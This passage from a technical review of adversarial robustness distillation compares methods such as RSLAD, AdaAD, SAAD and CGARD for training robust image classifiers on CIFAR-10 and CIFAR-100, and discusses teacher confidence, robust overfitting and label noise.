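The clean-image loss and the new attack resemble variants that Goldblum and colleagues had rejected. They found that adding a KL term on clean images sharply reduced robustness, and that generating attacks by maximizing the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Zi and colleagues used a different temperature and a different main student, which may explain the disagreement.

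### AutoAttack scores

Zi and colleagues compared the methods on two students. The teacher was the published TRADES WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 (53.08% under AutoAttack) and a WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-100 (30.03%). Each cell gives clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 second, at the best checkpoint:

| Dataset and student | PGD training | TRADES | ARD | RSLAD |
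|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.38% / 45.83% | 81.93% / 49.23% | 83.93% / 49.19% | 83.38% / 51.49% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 82.48% / 46.32% | 80.57% / 47.17% | 83.20% / 48.34% | 83.40% / 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.46% / 21.79% | 55.23% / 23.94% | 60.64% / 25.65% | 57.74% / 26.70% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 56.85% / 24.71% | 56.20% / 24.16% | 59.83% / 25.53% | 58.97% / 26.12% |

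RSLAD was the most robust in every row. Its advantage over ARD is less clear on CIFAR-100, where its ResNet-18 had one point more robust accuracy but almost three points less clean accuracy.

RSLAD also trained for 300 epochs, against 200 for ARD and 100 for the methods without a teacher. Zi and colleagues therefore retrained the other methods for 300 epochs on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Their best checkpoints scored 44.73% for PGD training, 49.50% for TRADES and 49.70% for ARD, so the extra epochs don't explain RSLAD's lead. The differences were larger at the end of training, when PGD training had dropped to 40.99% and ARD to 48.72%, while RSLAD still had 51.32%. With this teacher, RSLAD avoided nearly all of the usual overfitting.

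The Square attack gave no sign of gradient masking. All the students did better against it than against AutoAttack. RSLAD was again ahead, with its ResNet-18 student scoring 57.90% compared with 56.89% for ARD's.

### Hard labels against soft ones

Zi and colleagues attribute these gains to the soft labels of a robust teacher. To test this they swapped parts of ARD and RSLAD, training every version of the ResNet-18 for 300 epochs:

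| Loss | Attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

The new attack alone adds 0.65 points and the new loss alone adds 0.24, but together they add 1.8. Zi and colleagues reported no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The swap in the loss probably doesn't test soft labels. Zi and colleagues say they followed ARD's original settings, which set α to 1 on CIFAR-10 and so leave no hard label in the loss to replace. If so, switching to the RSLAD loss added a clean-image term and lowered the temperature from 30 to 1, and only the swap in the attack replaced a hard label with a soft one.

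Comparing PGD training with ARD at α = 1 is more informative. Both attack the cross-entropy with the hard label and train only on the perturbed image, so they differ mainly in the target and its temperature. After 300 epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.73% with PGD training and 49.70% with ARD.

A soft target might help for at least two reasons. It can show which classes look alike, and it can reflect uncertainty near the teacher's decision boundary, so the student doesn't have to be confident on every image in the box. But any target below 100% might provide much of the second benefit, even without a teacher.

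The control in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* addresses this. It runs RSLAD with labels from three sources. Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the correct class and spreads it over the others, in the same way for every image. PGD training with hard labels, also for 300 epochs, is added here for comparison:

| Target | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
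|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (PGD training) | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Standard-trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Zi and colleagues conclude that non-robust soft labels can't improve robustness. That is too strong for label smoothing, which beat PGD training by about three points. The comparison is rough because PGD training has no clean-image term and uses a different attack, but label smoothing alone could account for nearly half of the robust teacher's advantage at the best checkpoint. It accounts for much less at the end of training, when the student trained on smoothed labels had lost four points to overfitting and the robust teacher's student had lost almost none.

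The poor result for the standard-trained teacher also calls for some caution, because Al-Najjar and colleagues got 50.56% from a ResNet-18 with such a teacher. However, they matched logits, which contain more information about similar classes than nearly one-hot probabilities do.

The robust teacher therefore supplies something that uniform smoothing does not. This could be information about which classes are similar, or it could be higher confidence on easy images than on hard ones. To tell which, one could keep the teacher's probability for the correct class and divide the rest equally among the other classes, but Zi and colleagues did not try this.

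*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) mixed hard labels into RSLAD's soft labels and found that the hard labels raised clean accuracy, while the teacher's soft labels raised robustness. A nearly equal mixture gave the best compromise between the two.

Zi and colleagues also confirmed that the teacher should be given the clean image. When they gave it the perturbed image throughout, clean accuracy fell from 83.38% to 78.86% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.49% to 49.79%. When they changed only the target for the perturbed image, the two accuracies fell very little, to 82.95% and 51.26%, so most of the drop came from changing the attack.

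### What the teacher costs

On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 in 41.06 hours with ARD and 41.09 hours with PGD training. The teacher adds almost nothing to the student's training time, but these figures exclude the time needed to train the teacher. The teacher, a WideResNet, has 20 times as many weights as the student, needs about 70 times as many multiplications per image, and must also be adversarially trained.

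A defender can often download a robust teacher instead of training one, as Zi and colleagues did for both datasets. One teacher can also help train any number of students. Without a suitable public network, though, training both teacher and student takes far more computation than training the small network alone.

Goldblum and colleagues also made a faster version, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights. It took 5.15 hours and produced a student with 37.07% accuracy under PGD. The same shortcut without a teacher gave 23.13%.

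### More robust teachers can be worse

Zi and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with each of six teachers. As the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.23% (another ResNet-18) to 53.08% (the WideResNet-34-10), the student's rose from 50.75% to 51.49%. Two larger teachers, with accuracies of 56.86% and 57.20%, produced students with only 50.49% and 50.27%. Zi and colleagues call this robust saturation and suggest that the large teachers were too complex for the student to learn from. The differences between the students are small, and the two largest teachers came from another research group, so they differed from the other teachers in training as well as size.

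Much larger differences appeared when Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, repeated the experiment with networks from RobustBench. All four students in this table are ResNet-18s trained with RSLAD:

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's drop under PGD, best to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
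| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

TRADES, which uses no teacher, scored 46.46% in the same study, higher than the students of the last two teachers. One of those teachers led RobustBench in April 2026. ARD also scored below TRADES with these two, at 40.79% with Gowal's network and 41.66% with Bartoldson's.

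Lee and Chung found that the helpful and harmful teachers differed more clearly in confidence than in size. On images perturbed to fool the student, the two harmful teachers gave much more confident answers than the two helpful ones, and the harmful teachers' students overfitted badly. Size alone can't explain the difference in results, since Rebuffi's and Gowal's networks are about equally robust and the larger one produced the better student by ten points.

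To test this, they mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the predictions of Rebuffi's network. The more they added, the more the student's predictions on attacked images depended on which training data it had seen, and students with this instability tended to overfit more. This supports the idea that soft labels help partly because they are uncertain. But adding the true label also dilutes the teacher's information about similar classes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

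Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that a small network can't learn robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust checkpoint. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be confident about thousands of images that its student can't learn to recognise robustly.

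Their mathematical model shows why that would matter. Suppose there are two classes, and the student cannot use the one feature that identifies an image, so it predicts 0.5. If the teacher also predicts 0.5, the gradient (prediction minus target) is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher predicts 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and it stays large until the student finds some other way to fit the target. The only other thing the student can use is the random noise in that particular image, so it memorises the noise, which eventually weakens its robustness on other images.

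The model assumes the mismatch by blocking the student's access to the feature, so it shows the effects of such a mismatch but not how often one occurs in real networks. It does suggest a practical way to choose a teacher, based on the teacher's uncertainty on the images that the student can't learn. Lee and Chung also tested this on real images, and the uncertainty was a strong indicator of how robust the student would become.

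## Teachers shown the perturbed image

Several methods also show the teacher the perturbed image, so its answer can change with the image. A changed answer may reflect a real change in the image, or the attack may have fooled the teacher. No study of these methods checked the changed answers against human labels, so nobody knows how often each case occurs.

A robust teacher's training gives some reason to doubt its answer when a perturbation changes it. The teacher was trained to give the same answer across the whole box of allowed perturbations, so a change within the box means that training has partly failed on the image, whatever the image now shows.

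### Introspective Adversarial Distillation

Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), starts from the observation that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as training goes on. The adversarial examples are made to fool the student. As the student becomes more robust, only stronger perturbations still fool it, and these are more likely to fool the teacher too, so the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples falls.

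IAD gives the teacher's target more weight in the student's loss when the teacher assigns a higher probability to the original label on the perturbed image. As that probability falls, more weight goes to the student's own prediction for the clean image, which the paper calls introspection. For an image labelled "frog", the teacher's target gets most of the weight if the teacher still gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, but the student's own prediction gets most of it if that probability drops to 0.2.

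This rule treats any shift in the teacher's prediction away from the original label as a mistake. If an attack really has turned the frog into a deer and the teacher correctly predicts "deer", IAD reduces the teacher's influence when its prediction would be most useful.

IAD's weighting made little difference in later tests. Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with fifteen robust teachers from RobustBench. IAD beat ARD, which shows the teacher only clean images, with five of the fifteen teachers, and its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.06 points lower than ARD's. This may be because a confident teacher gives the original label a probability close to 1 on nearly every training image, so IAD hardly ever reduces the teacher's weight.

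### Searching for the largest disagreement

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, changed both the target and the attack. Their method, AdaAD, looks for the point in the box where teacher and student disagree most, and then trains the student to agree with the teacher at that point:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,T(x+\delta)\big)$$

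The full loss can also include a term that matches the two networks on the clean image.

RSLAD instead measures disagreement with the teacher's prediction on the clean image. In an invented example, the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for frog, deer and truck on the clean image, and the student predicts (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) at two different points in the box. The divergences have the teacher's prediction first, the order Lee and Chung use for both methods.

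| Point | Teacher's prediction at that point | Disagreement in RSLAD | Disagreement in AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.42 | 0 |
| B | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Suppose A and B are two perturbed versions of a frog image. The teacher and student agree on A, but only the teacher still classifies B as a frog. RSLAD treats the two images alike, while AdaAD selects B over A. Because the networks agree on A, AdaAD makes no correction there. This is correct if A looks halfway between a frog and a deer. If A still looks like a frog and both networks misclassify it, AdaAD leaves the error uncorrected, because its search finds only errors that the teacher and student don't share.

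Huang and colleagues argue that a single target for the whole box makes the student too smooth, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. The ideal target would be the true class probabilities for each perturbed image. No dataset contains these, so they use the teacher's prediction as an estimate. They don't test how good the estimate is. They also argue that AdaAD can search a larger box than other methods, because the point of greatest disagreement doesn't have to be an adversarial example.

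Their best ResNet-18 reached 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which they described in 2023 as a top result on RobustBench. That is a strong score for a network of this size, but training with extra data can lead to higher accuracy. RobustBench lists 58.50% for a closely related PreActResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained with generated images.

Zi and colleagues, who created RSLAD, had found that students did worse when the teacher received the perturbed image. Later comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether AdaAD overcomes this. In Lee and Chung's experiments, AdaAD beat RSLAD with all fifteen teachers, by 0.1 to 3.6 points and 1.5 on average. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two datasets with two students each, and AdaAD won only one of the four comparisons.

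AdaAD is also much slower than RSLAD and uses more memory. RSLAD needs the teacher's prediction only once per image, but AdaAD computes a gradient through the teacher at every step of the attack, which normally has ten steps. On one A6000 graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 17.8 epochs per hour for ARD, 10.9 for RSLAD and 1.2 for AdaAD. At those speeds, 200 epochs take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD and almost seven days with AdaAD. Peak memory was 4.7 GB for ARD and RSLAD and 26.8 GB for AdaAD.

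Huang and colleagues combine AdaAD with IAD, so that the student relies less on the teacher's predictions where they seem unreliable. They call the combination AdaIAD and include it in their published code.

### Perturbations that transfer to the teacher

Some of the most robust teachers produce students that are weaker than networks trained without a teacher. According to Lee and Chung (2025), this happens because these teachers' predictions hardly change when they are given the student's adversarial examples.

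To measure the response, they compute two perturbations for each image: δ_S, which attacks the student, and δ_T, which attacks the teacher. They call the image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image is transferable if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's prediction closer to its prediction under a worst-case attack on the teacher itself than to its prediction on the clean image. Suppose the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.3, 0.65, 0.05) under its own attack. If the teacher predicts (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) under the student's perturbation, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 0.09, so the image is transferable. If it predicts (0.88, 0.07, 0.05) instead, the left side is 0.004 and the right side is 0.79, so the image is not transferable.

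The share of transferable training images was 98% for Chen's WideResNet-34-10 and 68% for Rebuffi's network, the two helpful teachers. It was 20% for Bartoldson's network and 15% for Gowal's WideResNet-28-10, the two harmful ones.

That is a correlation, but Lee and Chung also varied the training images directly. They trained a student with RSLAD on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, with Bartoldson's network as the teacher, then continued on either the 4,839 transferable images or the other 45,161. The student scored 44.00% under AutoAttack with the small set, 43.05% with the large one, and 44.42% when training continued on all the images. Including the other nine tenths of the images in the later epochs therefore added only 0.42 points to the small set's score.

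Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps all the images but weights them differently. Computing δ_T for every image would be slow, so SAAD weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on x + δ_S. The entropy is 0.86 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and 0.06 for (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), so the first image counts about fourteen times as much as the second. Entropy is an imperfect substitute for computing δ_T, since a transferable image has higher entropy than a non-transferable one only about 77% of the time.

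SAAD builds on AdaAD and on IGDM, an extension of AdaAD that also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes between the clean and the perturbed image. It speeds up the attack by computing the teacher's gradient once, at the clean image, and using it to estimate how the teacher's score for the correct class changes at later steps. This raises the speed to 4.8 epochs per hour. These are the AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10:

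| Method | Bartoldson's network as teacher | Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 as teacher | Chen's WideResNet-34-20 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 44.42% | 40.57% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 44.55% | 43.27% | 52.43% |
| IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% | 52.69% |

With the two harmful teachers, SAAD is more than five points ahead of IGDM and about four points ahead of TRADES. SAAD makes almost no difference with Chen's network. Plain AdaAD with Chen's network also beats SAAD with either of the other teachers, so choosing a good teacher, when possible, helps more than the weighting does.

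Part of SAAD's lead comes from weight averaging, which none of the other methods in the table use. When Lee and Chung added it to IGDM with Gowal's network as the teacher, accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. This gain accounts for 3.4 points of the 5.6-point gap between IGDM and SAAD.

Lee and Chung also tested whether the teacher needs to see the perturbed image, by computing the weights from the entropy of its prediction on the clean image instead. The student's accuracy dropped from 50.34% to 48.11% with Bartoldson's network and from 50.35% to 47.85% with Gowal's. The teacher's response to the perturbation is therefore useful in training, but we can't tell from this test whether the response matches what a person would see.

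SAAD gives less weight to images on which the teacher is confident, which can reduce clean accuracy. A variant, SAAD-C, trains the student on the teacher's predictions for the clean versions of those images. With Gowal's network, this raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.35% to 49.72%.

### How often the teacher abandons the original label

SAAD gives the most weight to the teacher's least certain predictions, which could also be its least accurate. To check this, Lee and Chung perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images by attacking trained students, ran the teachers on the perturbed images, and sorted the images by the entropy of the teachers' predictions. Both teachers were more than 94% accurate even on the most uncertain fifth of the images. Lee and Chung conclude that uncertain predictions are still reliable targets.

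The two teachers were 98.73% and 99.39% accurate on the training images. The more accurate one disagreed with the label on about 305 of the 50,000 images. About 294 of those were among the 10,000 most uncertain images, where its accuracy was 97.06%. SAAD gives these 10,000 images the most weight.

Accuracy here measures how often the teacher agreed with the dataset's label for the clean image, so a teacher would lose accuracy by correctly classifying a picture whose class the perturbation had changed. The high scores may also reflect memorised labels, because robust CIFAR-10 networks are normally trained on these same images and labels.

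The result seems to conflict with the IAD paper, which found teachers unreliable on the student's adversarial examples. The two studies used different teachers, so both could be right. Overconfidence seems to be a bigger problem than wrong answers for the strong networks Lee and Chung tested.

They also tried correcting the teacher by swapping the probabilities of its top class and the original label whenever the two differed. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.35% to 50.07%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.69% to 83.86%. If this teacher disagreed with the labels as rarely as the other two did, the correction affected only about one image in a hundred, so it might have little effect on the final score even if a large share of those targets had been wrong.

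Human labels would settle what these disagreements are. A few people could classify all 305 images on which the better teacher disagreed with the original label in a few hours. Labeling a sample of the images on which it kept the original label would be just as informative, since some of those may have changed class too. The existing human labels for attacked CIFAR-10 images can't be used for this, because they cover test images attacked to fool a different network.

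### Why a confident teacher can fail

Lee and Chung also proved a theorem about their 2026 model, in which a confident teacher makes its student memorise noise. Each image consists of several patches, one containing the signal and the others random noise. In most images the signal is a feature u that the student can learn, but in a few it is a feature v that the student's weights cannot respond to.

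Both teachers are robust and confident on images with u. The good teacher does not use v, so it gives each class a probability of one half on images with v. The bad teacher uses v and is confident on those images too. It is the better classifier, and "bad" refers only to its effect on this student.

The main theorem says that, with high probability, the student learns u from either teacher. With the good teacher, its error under attack on new images with u approaches zero. With the bad teacher, the error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. The proof follows the training process:

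1. The student learns u early. Its predictions on images with u soon match the teacher's, and those images stop changing the weights.
2. With the bad teacher, the images with v still produce sizeable updates, and these make the student memorise noise.
3. The memorised noise gives an attacker a direction in which a small change strongly affects the student's output. Adding that change to a new image can outweigh the signal from u.

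The bad teacher's soft labels are so close to one-hot that the student's updates are almost the same as in ordinary adversarial training. In the model, ordinary adversarial training fails for the same reason, but succeeds if the training set contains no images with v.

The model limits the number of images with v to roughly the logarithm of the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions that is about ten images, whereas thousands of CIFAR-10 training images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18. The guarantee for the good teacher also holds only up to a certain training time, which is longer than the bad teacher's student takes to memorise noise. The teacher in the model receives only the clean image, so the harm occurs even without showing it the perturbed one.

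Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 training sets in which 0% to 20% of the images came from the unlearnable group. As this share rose, robust test accuracy fell for PGD training and for students of a network by Gowal and colleagues, but it stayed stable even at 20% for students of a network by Chen and Lee. These students never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which is consistent with the idea that they had not fitted the unlearnable ones.

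Students were more robust when the teacher was less certain, whether the teacher saw clean or perturbed images. With a very confident teacher, RSLAD's student scored 38.40% under AutoAttack and AdaAD's scored 40.51%. With a much less certain teacher, the scores were 49.86% and 52.08%. Across five distillation methods, changing the teacher changed the score by about ten points on average, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher differed by four to six points.

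One teacher's average entropy on the unlearnable images was 0.059, roughly what results from putting about 99% of the probability on one class. The other's was 1.882, roughly the entropy of an even split over six or seven classes. A teacher that uncertain on hard images may be fairly uncertain on all images, so comparing these two doesn't show whether uncertainty on the unlearnable images matters specifically or whether softer targets in general would work as well.

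Finding the unlearnable images with dozens of networks would take too long just to choose a teacher, so Lee and Chung use the training images that a single PGD-trained network misclassifies at its most robust checkpoint. They attack these images and choose the candidate teacher whose predictions on them have the highest average entropy. Across a collection of public networks, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was negatively correlated with the student's robustness.

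It is unclear whether the unlearnable images reflect a fault in the data or the student's limited capacity. Lee and Chung argue that the data aren't at fault, because larger networks fail on fewer of these images. But larger networks are also better at memorising wrong labels, so this doesn't prove that the labels are right. Some of the images may be ambiguous, or become so after an attack. For those, the uncertain teacher would be giving the same answer as a person, which would explain its benefit more simply than the student's limited capacity does. Nobody has tested this by asking people to label the images.

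### Mixing two of the teacher's answers

Two recent methods soften the teacher's response to the perturbed image by mixing it with a second answer. In Dice Adversarial Robustness Distillation (DARD), Zou and colleagues average the teacher's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. If these are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.65, 0.05), the target is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). As in OA-AT's mixed target, the original class usually stays first but loses some of its lead. (The loss printed in the paper contains only the clean prediction, but the text describes the average.)

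DARD also uses its own attack, adapted from one for image segmentation. The attack concentrates on correctly classified images at first and gradually gives more weight to those it has pushed into the wrong class. The student trains only on the perturbed images. With a ResNet-18 student, DARD scored 47.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 23.44% on CIFAR-100, about two points above ARD on both datasets in the same study. A version that also trained on clean images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.56% to 85.88% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.58%.

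These gains are smaller than the differences between the results that research groups report for the same method. For PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung (2025) report 40.85% and Li and colleagues report 48.04%. The second figure is higher than DARD's, even though PGD training uses no teacher, so comparisons are informative only within a study.

Li and colleagues' own method, Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation (CGARD), replaces the clean image in the mixture with a nearby one that suits the teacher better. It searches the box for two images at once, x_S for the student and x_T for the teacher, and makes the student's prediction on x_S and the teacher's prediction on x_T as different as possible. A constraint limits the search for x_T:

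$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T(x_T),\,y\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),\,y\big)$$

The teacher must be at least as confident in the original label on x_T as on the clean image. Whenever a step violates this, the search for x_T restarts from the clean image. The student then minimises

$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_T)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_S)\big)+0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_S)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_S)\big)$$

Both terms use the same student prediction, so their combined gradient is the same as for a single target that averages the teacher's predictions, with 30% weight on x_T and 70% on x_S. If those predictions are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), the combined target is about (0.64, 0.32, 0.04).

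Li and colleagues justify the search for x_T with a bound on the teacher's robustness. A lower cross-entropy guarantees a larger gap between the teacher's score for the correct class and its next-highest score. For example, reducing the cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the guaranteed gap from 2.25 to 2.97. A larger gap means an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the teacher's answer. The bound doesn't show that the student will learn more from such an image.

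They trained all the methods below themselves, with the same WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher for every distillation method. The scores are for AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.04% | 45.11% | 24.68% | 23.25% |
| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% | 26.42% | 26.02% |
| IAD | 50.10% | 48.06% | 26.80% | 26.36% |
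| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% | 28.00% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 49.95% | 27.80% | 25.55% |
| CGARD | 52.46% | 50.86% | 28.49% | 27.66% |

CGARD came first in every column, but it led the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained with CGARD also had lower clean accuracy than the one trained with AdaAD, at 82.96% compared with 84.28%.

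On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the two terms of the loss scored 51.84% and 51.83% alone, slightly below AdaAD, so any advantage seems to come from combining them. Searching for both images together also helped. When Li and colleagues instead fixed the teacher's image before attacking the student, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 51.01%, although clean accuracy rose to 84.25%.

The constraint on x_T assumes that the original label is still correct for that image. If the box contains an image that people would call a deer, and the teacher recognises the deer, CGARD rejects that image as x_T. The target can then reflect the new class only through the teacher's answer on x_S. That answer has the larger weight, but the attack chose x_S to mislead the student.

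## A copy of the network as its own teacher

A separate teacher takes time to train, and a badly chosen one can leave the student less robust than training without a teacher. A defender can avoid both problems by using a copy of the network itself. The copy can be a running average of the network's weights during training, or the original network, frozen before training starts. Averaged copies have mainly reduced overfitting in image classifiers. Frozen copies have made image encoders and language models harder to manipulate. OA-AT also takes part of its target from the network's own predictions, but it uses them to estimate when an attack has changed the picture.

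### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs seldom lower a network's test accuracy when it trains on clean images, but they can lower its robust test accuracy in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, using PGD training on CIFAR-10 with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

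The overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. Robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, by 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and, with a perturbation bound of 4/255, by 22.8 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. TRADES overfitted too, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result for TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, several ways of altering the training images, and smoother learning-rate schedules, but none did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied a lot between epochs. However, the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often isn't the one with the best clean accuracy.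 Overfitting is still a problem, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, describes it as significant.

### The original label as a noisy label

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, blame the training targets. An attack can make an image more ambiguous without turning it into another object, but the training label stays the same. Suppose people would call a perturbed image a frog 90% of the time, and a deer or a truck 5% of the time each. The correct target is then (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), but adversarial training uses (1, 0, 0). The total variation distance between the two, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1. Over many such images, this has the same effect as mislabelling at least 10% of the training set. Networks can memorise wrong labels, which makes them perform worse on new images.

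Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the share of wrong labels:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here q is the average probability that the assigned label is correct on clean images, L limits how fast this probability changes as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature. As long as the second term is small, the noise grows with the perturbation bound ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. The theorem requires the probability to curve in every direction around an image, which is a strong assumption in 3,072 dimensions. If every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the theorem predicts no noise.

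The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by attacking an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With a perturbation bound of 16/255, the new network overfitted badly, but a network trained on the clean versions did not. Random noise of strength 80/255 also caused no overfitting, so disturbing the images isn't enough to cause it. In full adversarial training, overfitting also disappeared at small perturbation bounds and on images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

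They also trained for far longer than usual. After about 1,000 epochs, the robust test error of a fairly large network started to fall again. Researchers had seen this second improvement in ordinary training, often when many training labels were wrong.

These results fit the label-noise account, but nobody labelled the perturbed images in these experiments. Adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in other ways, such as having patterns that networks can learn. Images that an ensemble classifies confidently are also easy images, so the result on them also fits Lee and Chung's explanation that a network overfits because it can't learn some images robustly. Bartoldson and colleagues did collect human labels, which show that some attacks at 8/255 change or obscure the object.

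Label noise can't be the only cause of overfitting. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studied linear classifiers and allowed only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Classifiers that fitted the attacked training data as closely as possible still did worse than those whose training stopped early.

A lack of network capacity is a less likely cause of the overfitting. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which makes their robustness provable. After 3,000 epochs, they classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but did much worse on test images. They had enough capacity for the training set, though possibly not for the full variety of images that set came from. *PRBench* lists several other theoretical explanations.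 One attributes the overfitting to the loss, which is less smooth when it is a maximum over all permitted perturbations.

### Training a second copy on the first copy's answers

If the one-hot label is too confident, the network's own predictions might be a better target. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with self-distillation, in which a trained network supplies soft labels for a new network with the same architecture. They used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking.

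Dong and colleagues refined the self-distillation. They adversarially train a first network, give it the perturbed image, and use this target for the second network:

$$t = \lambda\, f_{\hat\theta}(x+\delta;\,T) + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

where θ̂ stands for the first network's fixed weights, T is the softmax temperature and λ the first network's share of the target. Chen and colleagues had suggested T = 2 and λ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues instead choose the values that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images, which came to T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

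These are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 for a PreActResNet-18:

| Target | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10, last checkpoint | CIFAR-100, best checkpoint | CIFAR-100, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 47.35% | 41.42% | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| Self-distillation, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 25.77% | 23.58% |
| Self-distillation, chosen T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% | 26.36% | 26.24% |

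With the chosen values, overfitting almost disappears. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint improves by less than two points, so the method mostly prevents a loss that early stopping would also have avoided. Unlike early stopping, however, it lets the network continue training, and on CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint's clean accuracy also rose from 82.67% to 84.26%.

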